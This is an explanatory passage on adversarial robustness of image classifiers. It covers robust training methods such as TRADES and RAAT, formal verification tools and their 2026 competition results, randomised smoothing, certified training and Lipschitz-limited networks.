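Computation can be a separate obstacle to robustness. Nakkiran describes a task constructed by Bubeck and colleagues that has a robust classifier and enough data to identify it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no fast algorithm can find that classifier, although an ordinary accurate one is easy to learn. Like the hard cases for non-convex training, the task is artificial, and it is not known whether classifying photographs poses a similar problem.

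### Attempts to narrow the gap

If data are the main limit, unlabelled images should help, because an ordinary classifier can label them. In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, one labelled example gives a classifier accurate enough to label thousands of others, and averaging those examples gives robust weights. Wang and colleagues (*Robust Alignment*, 2026) prove that order √d unlabelled examples are enough to close the gap between standard and robust learning in this task. Generated images can also help. Prach and Lampert found that their scaling trend continued when they added images generated by a diffusion model trained to imitate CIFAR-10.

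TRADES, a widely used alternative to ordinary adversarial training, changes the objective instead. It minimises

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in Δ of difference(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term penalises wrong predictions on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the network's predicted probabilities when the image is altered within the allowed limits, whether or not those probabilities were right. The coefficient β sets the weight of stability relative to clean accuracy.

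Yang and colleagues tested three values of β on CIFAR-10, measuring robust accuracy against a 10-step gradient attack. Raising β from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 43.7% to 48.6% and lowered clean accuracy only from 85.0% to 84.5%. Both settings did better than ordinary adversarial training on both measures. Adding dropout raised the β = 6 network to 52.3% robust accuracy and 84.7% clean accuracy. Dropout is a standard way to improve accuracy on new images, so this gain fits the view that much of the accuracy lost to robust training is due to poor generalisation. The network was still nine percentage points less accurate on clean images than one with standard training.

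*Robust Alignment* describes a more recent method, RAAT. Its designers looked at training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can flip with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly affected the network's robustness, but improved its clean accuracy. RAAT therefore uses smaller changes for them. It also attacks two altered copies of each image, blends the results, and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

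| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% |

Here TRADES lost over three points of clean accuracy and gained about one point of robust accuracy, so its advantage in Yang and colleagues' experiments is not general. RAAT improved both numbers, but only slightly. VanillaBench lists 93.0% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, so RAAT recovered less than a tenth of what ordinary adversarial training had lost.

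Mixed classifiers combine an ordinary network with a robust one by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. If the robust network has 60% of the weight, the ordinary network cannot change the answer when the robust network's highest probability is more than 0.67 above its second highest. When the gap is smaller, the more accurate ordinary network can change it. MixedNUTS, which refines this idea, has the highest clean accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in VanillaBench under the ℓ∞ budget, at 95.2%. That is still 4.3 points below the best ordinary network, and every prediction requires running two networks.

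The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to plan for a trade-off among accuracy, robustness and fairness. Its 2025 report *Adversarial Machine Learning* concludes that developers cannot maximise all three at once and may have to decide which matters most for a given use. This is sound advice for anyone choosing among current networks, but the evidence from image classification does not establish that the trade-off is unavoidable in principle. The image classes appear to be well separated, and more data keeps improving robust accuracy.

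## What can be proved about a network once it is trained?

Neither standard nor adversarial training guarantees a robust network. Once training ends, however, the weights are fixed, so for a given image, either some change within the perturbation budget alters the network's answer or none does. A verifier is a program that tries to determine which is true by finding such a change or proving that none exists.

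### Checking every case

For any fixed pattern of on and off units, a ReLU network's output is linear in its input, so linear programming can find the smallest lead that the correct label has over another label when changes to the input stay within an ℓ∞ limit. But n units can form up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that avoids most of these cases by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The algorithm treats the input and output of each ReLU as two variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function, then fixes the violations one by one. It only occasionally has to consider a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned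 aircraft called ACAS Xu. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only about 10 to 20 hidden units.

Katz and colleagues also point out that verification is NP-complete. A set of test networks described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows why, because each network encodes a logic puzzle. Every true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For a condition such as "A or B or not C", the network can use the unit

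ReLU(c − a − b)

which outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when every condition holds. Inputs such as 0.5 could cheat, so the second output adds up

ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

over all the variables. This expression is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. To prove that no input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, a verifier has to prove that the puzzle has no solution. Like the hardness of training, this is a worst-case result, and typical networks may be easier to verify.

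### Carrying intervals through the layers

A cheaper method is to calculate a range for each unit's output, one layer at a time. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units, and the score

s = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

where a positive score gives the right label. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the score is between −0.5 and 1.5. This range is correct but too wide to prove that the answer is always right. The two units are never on together, so the score never actually falls below 0.5. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the units as independent.

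Branching solves the problem by treating two cases separately. If x is at least 0, the second unit is off and the score is at least 0.5. If x is at most 0, the first unit is off and the same bound holds. These cases cover every x, so the answer cannot change. Verifiers that use this method, called branch and bound, keep splitting only the cases that their bounds have not yet settled.

The ranges become looser with depth. Let z₁ be the sum of the two units, and add two more pairs of units:

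z₂ = ReLU(z₁ − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − z₁)

z₃ = ReLU(z₂ − 0.25) + ReLU(0.25 − z₂)

| Value | True range | Interval bound | Interval bound after splitting at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| z₂ | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| z₃ | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

Without splitting, the interval is twice as wide as the true range after one pair, four times after two and eight times after three. One split halves the width. To get the exact range of z₃, a verifier would also have to split at z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0.25, which makes eight cases in total.

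Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two linear bounds cancels x and shows that z₁ is at most 1, without any split. The verifier α,β-CROWN carries linear bounds of this kind through the network, tightens them with gradient steps, and splits where they are still too loose.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

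α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition. In the main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Each problem gives a network, a property to check and a time limit. The table shows some of its results:

| Networks | Problems settled |
|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units | 1,080 of 1,080 |
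| TinyImageNet ResNet | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 160 of 200 |
| Image networks trained to be verifiable | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 123 of 200 |

Some ACAS Xu problems originally took days or never finished. Three verifiers now solve all of them within about two minutes each. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall with 3,108 problems settled. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

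The 94% figure depends heavily on the choice of problems, since nearly a third of them involve the small sentence classifiers. The image problems are harder than average because their designers removed many easy cases. α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of the 60 problems with networks trained to be verifiable in earlier 1,000-second runs. The percentages therefore don't estimate how robust the networks are.

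Network size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for a network with 138 million weights, though some of them allowed changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 weights, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsolved, even with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the designers had excluded images with known adversarial examples, so this test is unlikely to expose false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tests.

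Verifiers are software and can have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that rounding can change the verdict when a score is extremely close to the boundary. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

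### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, and p is above ½, no change with an ℓ2 length below

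σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible case, in which the original network's boundary is flat and the change moves the input straight towards it. If a noisy copy stays on the right side with probability p, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away. Moving the input by a distance r lowers the probability to

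Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

which reaches ½ when r equals σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other shape of boundary with the same p, the majority survives a change at least as long.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate is statistical. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to choose the label and another 10,000 to estimate a lower bound on p, with a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If 9,100 of the 10,000 copies receive the chosen label, the bound is about 0.90. If the bound is below ½, the classifier gives no answer. Across 10,000 test images, this procedure could produce an average of up to about ten false certificates.

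The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 agree, the lower bound on p is 0.9993, so the radius is at most about 3.2σ. Using 100,000 copies raises this limit only to 3.8σ. More noise increases the radius for a given p but also makes the images harder to classify, so p tends to fall.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, which may still be fragile on the clean image. To get the guarantee, a user has to classify thousands of noisy copies of each image. But smoothing works with any type of network, because the proof uses only the network's answers.

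### Training with interval bounds

Networks are easier to verify if they are trained for it. Interval-based training computes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others, then takes the cross-entropy of these scores. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas the attacks in adversarial training give a lower bound.

Minimising the upper bound alone costs a lot of accuracy, so newer methods mix the two:

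loss = α · interval loss + (1 − α) · attack loss

where α is between 0 and 1. In the results collected by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, this mixture raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.5% to 78.8% at a budget of 2/255. Certified accuracy, the share of test images with both a correct answer and a proof, rose from 56.0% to 64.4%. The mixed loss is not itself a bound on the worst-case loss, so the guarantee comes entirely from verification after training.

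Intervals are the loosest of the common bounds, yet training with tighter linear bounds, which measure the worst case more accurately, usually gives worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work. Tighter bounds can make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise, and training with intervals produces networks on which intervals are fairly tight.

AD-CERT changes the attack part of the loss. It trains the network to give an attacked image the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the clean image. In the paper that introduced it, AD-CERT slightly improved certified accuracy over earlier ReLU networks on every dataset and perturbation size tested.

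Progress at larger perturbation budgets has been slow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned older and newer methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Plain interval training reached 35.4% certified accuracy and the mixed loss 35.3%, though the mixed loss had higher clean accuracy (54.2% against 51.0%). They also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test images, and they did the same in their own main experiments. Tuning on separate images gave worse results, so the published figures are probably too high.

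### Networks with a Lipschitz limit

A network can also have a guarantee built into its design. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change to its input. If L is measured with the ℓ2 norm and the highest score leads the second highest by m, no change shorter than

m/(√2 · L)

can alter the answer. For L = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.14, or 36/255. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, emphasise that this certificate takes only one pass through the network, with no search and no sampling.

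A useful value for L is hard to find. As *LiST* (2026) explains, a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. With 20 layers that could each double a change, this bound is about a million, which makes the certified radius almost zero. Designers therefore build layers that cannot stretch any change, for example by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), engineers can enforce most of these constraints by rewriting the weights in another form, which adds little to the training time.

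Lipschitz-limited networks have been hard to scale up. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained versions with one to two billion weights. On ImageNet, these improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz-limited networks by up to 8% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Melis and colleagues measured both for their AD-CERT networks. The last column gives the highest certified accuracy for any network in their study, in the work of Kaulen and colleagues, or among the competition's networks:

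| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Highest certified, any network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 30.7% |

For the AD-CERT networks, the difference between the two middle columns is the share of images that neither an attack nor a proof settled. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this share is small enough that the network's true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point.

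Robust accuracy can be much less certain for other networks. The adversarially trained teacher for the 8/255 network had 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues therefore put its certified accuracy at about zero. Ten images are too few to establish that, since a network with 25% certified accuracy would fail on all ten about 6% of the time. A timeout also doesn't show that an adversarial example exists. In the competition's data, a wide network trained to be verifiable at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on another 14.3% of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

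The best networks of each kind are much further apart. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard has 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the highest certified accuracy is 40.4%, from SortNet, a Lipschitz-limited network. Much of this 35-point gap probably comes from restricting the network to functions that a verifier can handle. The AD-CERT network at 8/255, for instance, had the same architecture as its teacher but was 20 points less accurate on clean images. The gap doesn't measure how many adversarial examples AutoAttack misses, because the two figures come from different networks. On the AD-CERT networks, AutoAttack can have missed only a few.

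### What a certificate covers

A certificate holds for one norm and one budget. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 image covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.64/√3072 ≈ 0.012, or about 3/255, well short of the usual 8/255. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 doesn't cover a change of 9/255 to even a single colour value. Neither certificate covers changes such as rotating the image or adding rain to the scene.

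A proof of robustness also holds only for the inputs that someone has checked. A certified accuracy of 40% on test images estimates the certified accuracy on new images from the same source, but doesn't show which new answers are robust. A Lipschitz-limited network can provide a certificate with each new answer, and a smoothed classifier can too, but it needs thousands of passes through the network for each one. Exact verification may take minutes per image and still fail.

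A robustness certificate proves that a network's answer will not change under a specified range of changes to the input, but it does not prove that the answer is right. A network that calls every image a cat is perfectly robust, so a verifier could certify all of its answers, including the wrong ones. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers by checking them against the labels of the test images, which is not possible for new images without labels.

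Verification can establish correctness when people can specify the right answer. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues proved that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. The proof covers a whole region of possible inputs, not just the neighbourhoods of chosen examples. Nobody has a comparable formula for which arrays of pixels show a cat, so proofs about image classifiers usually start from labelled photographs.
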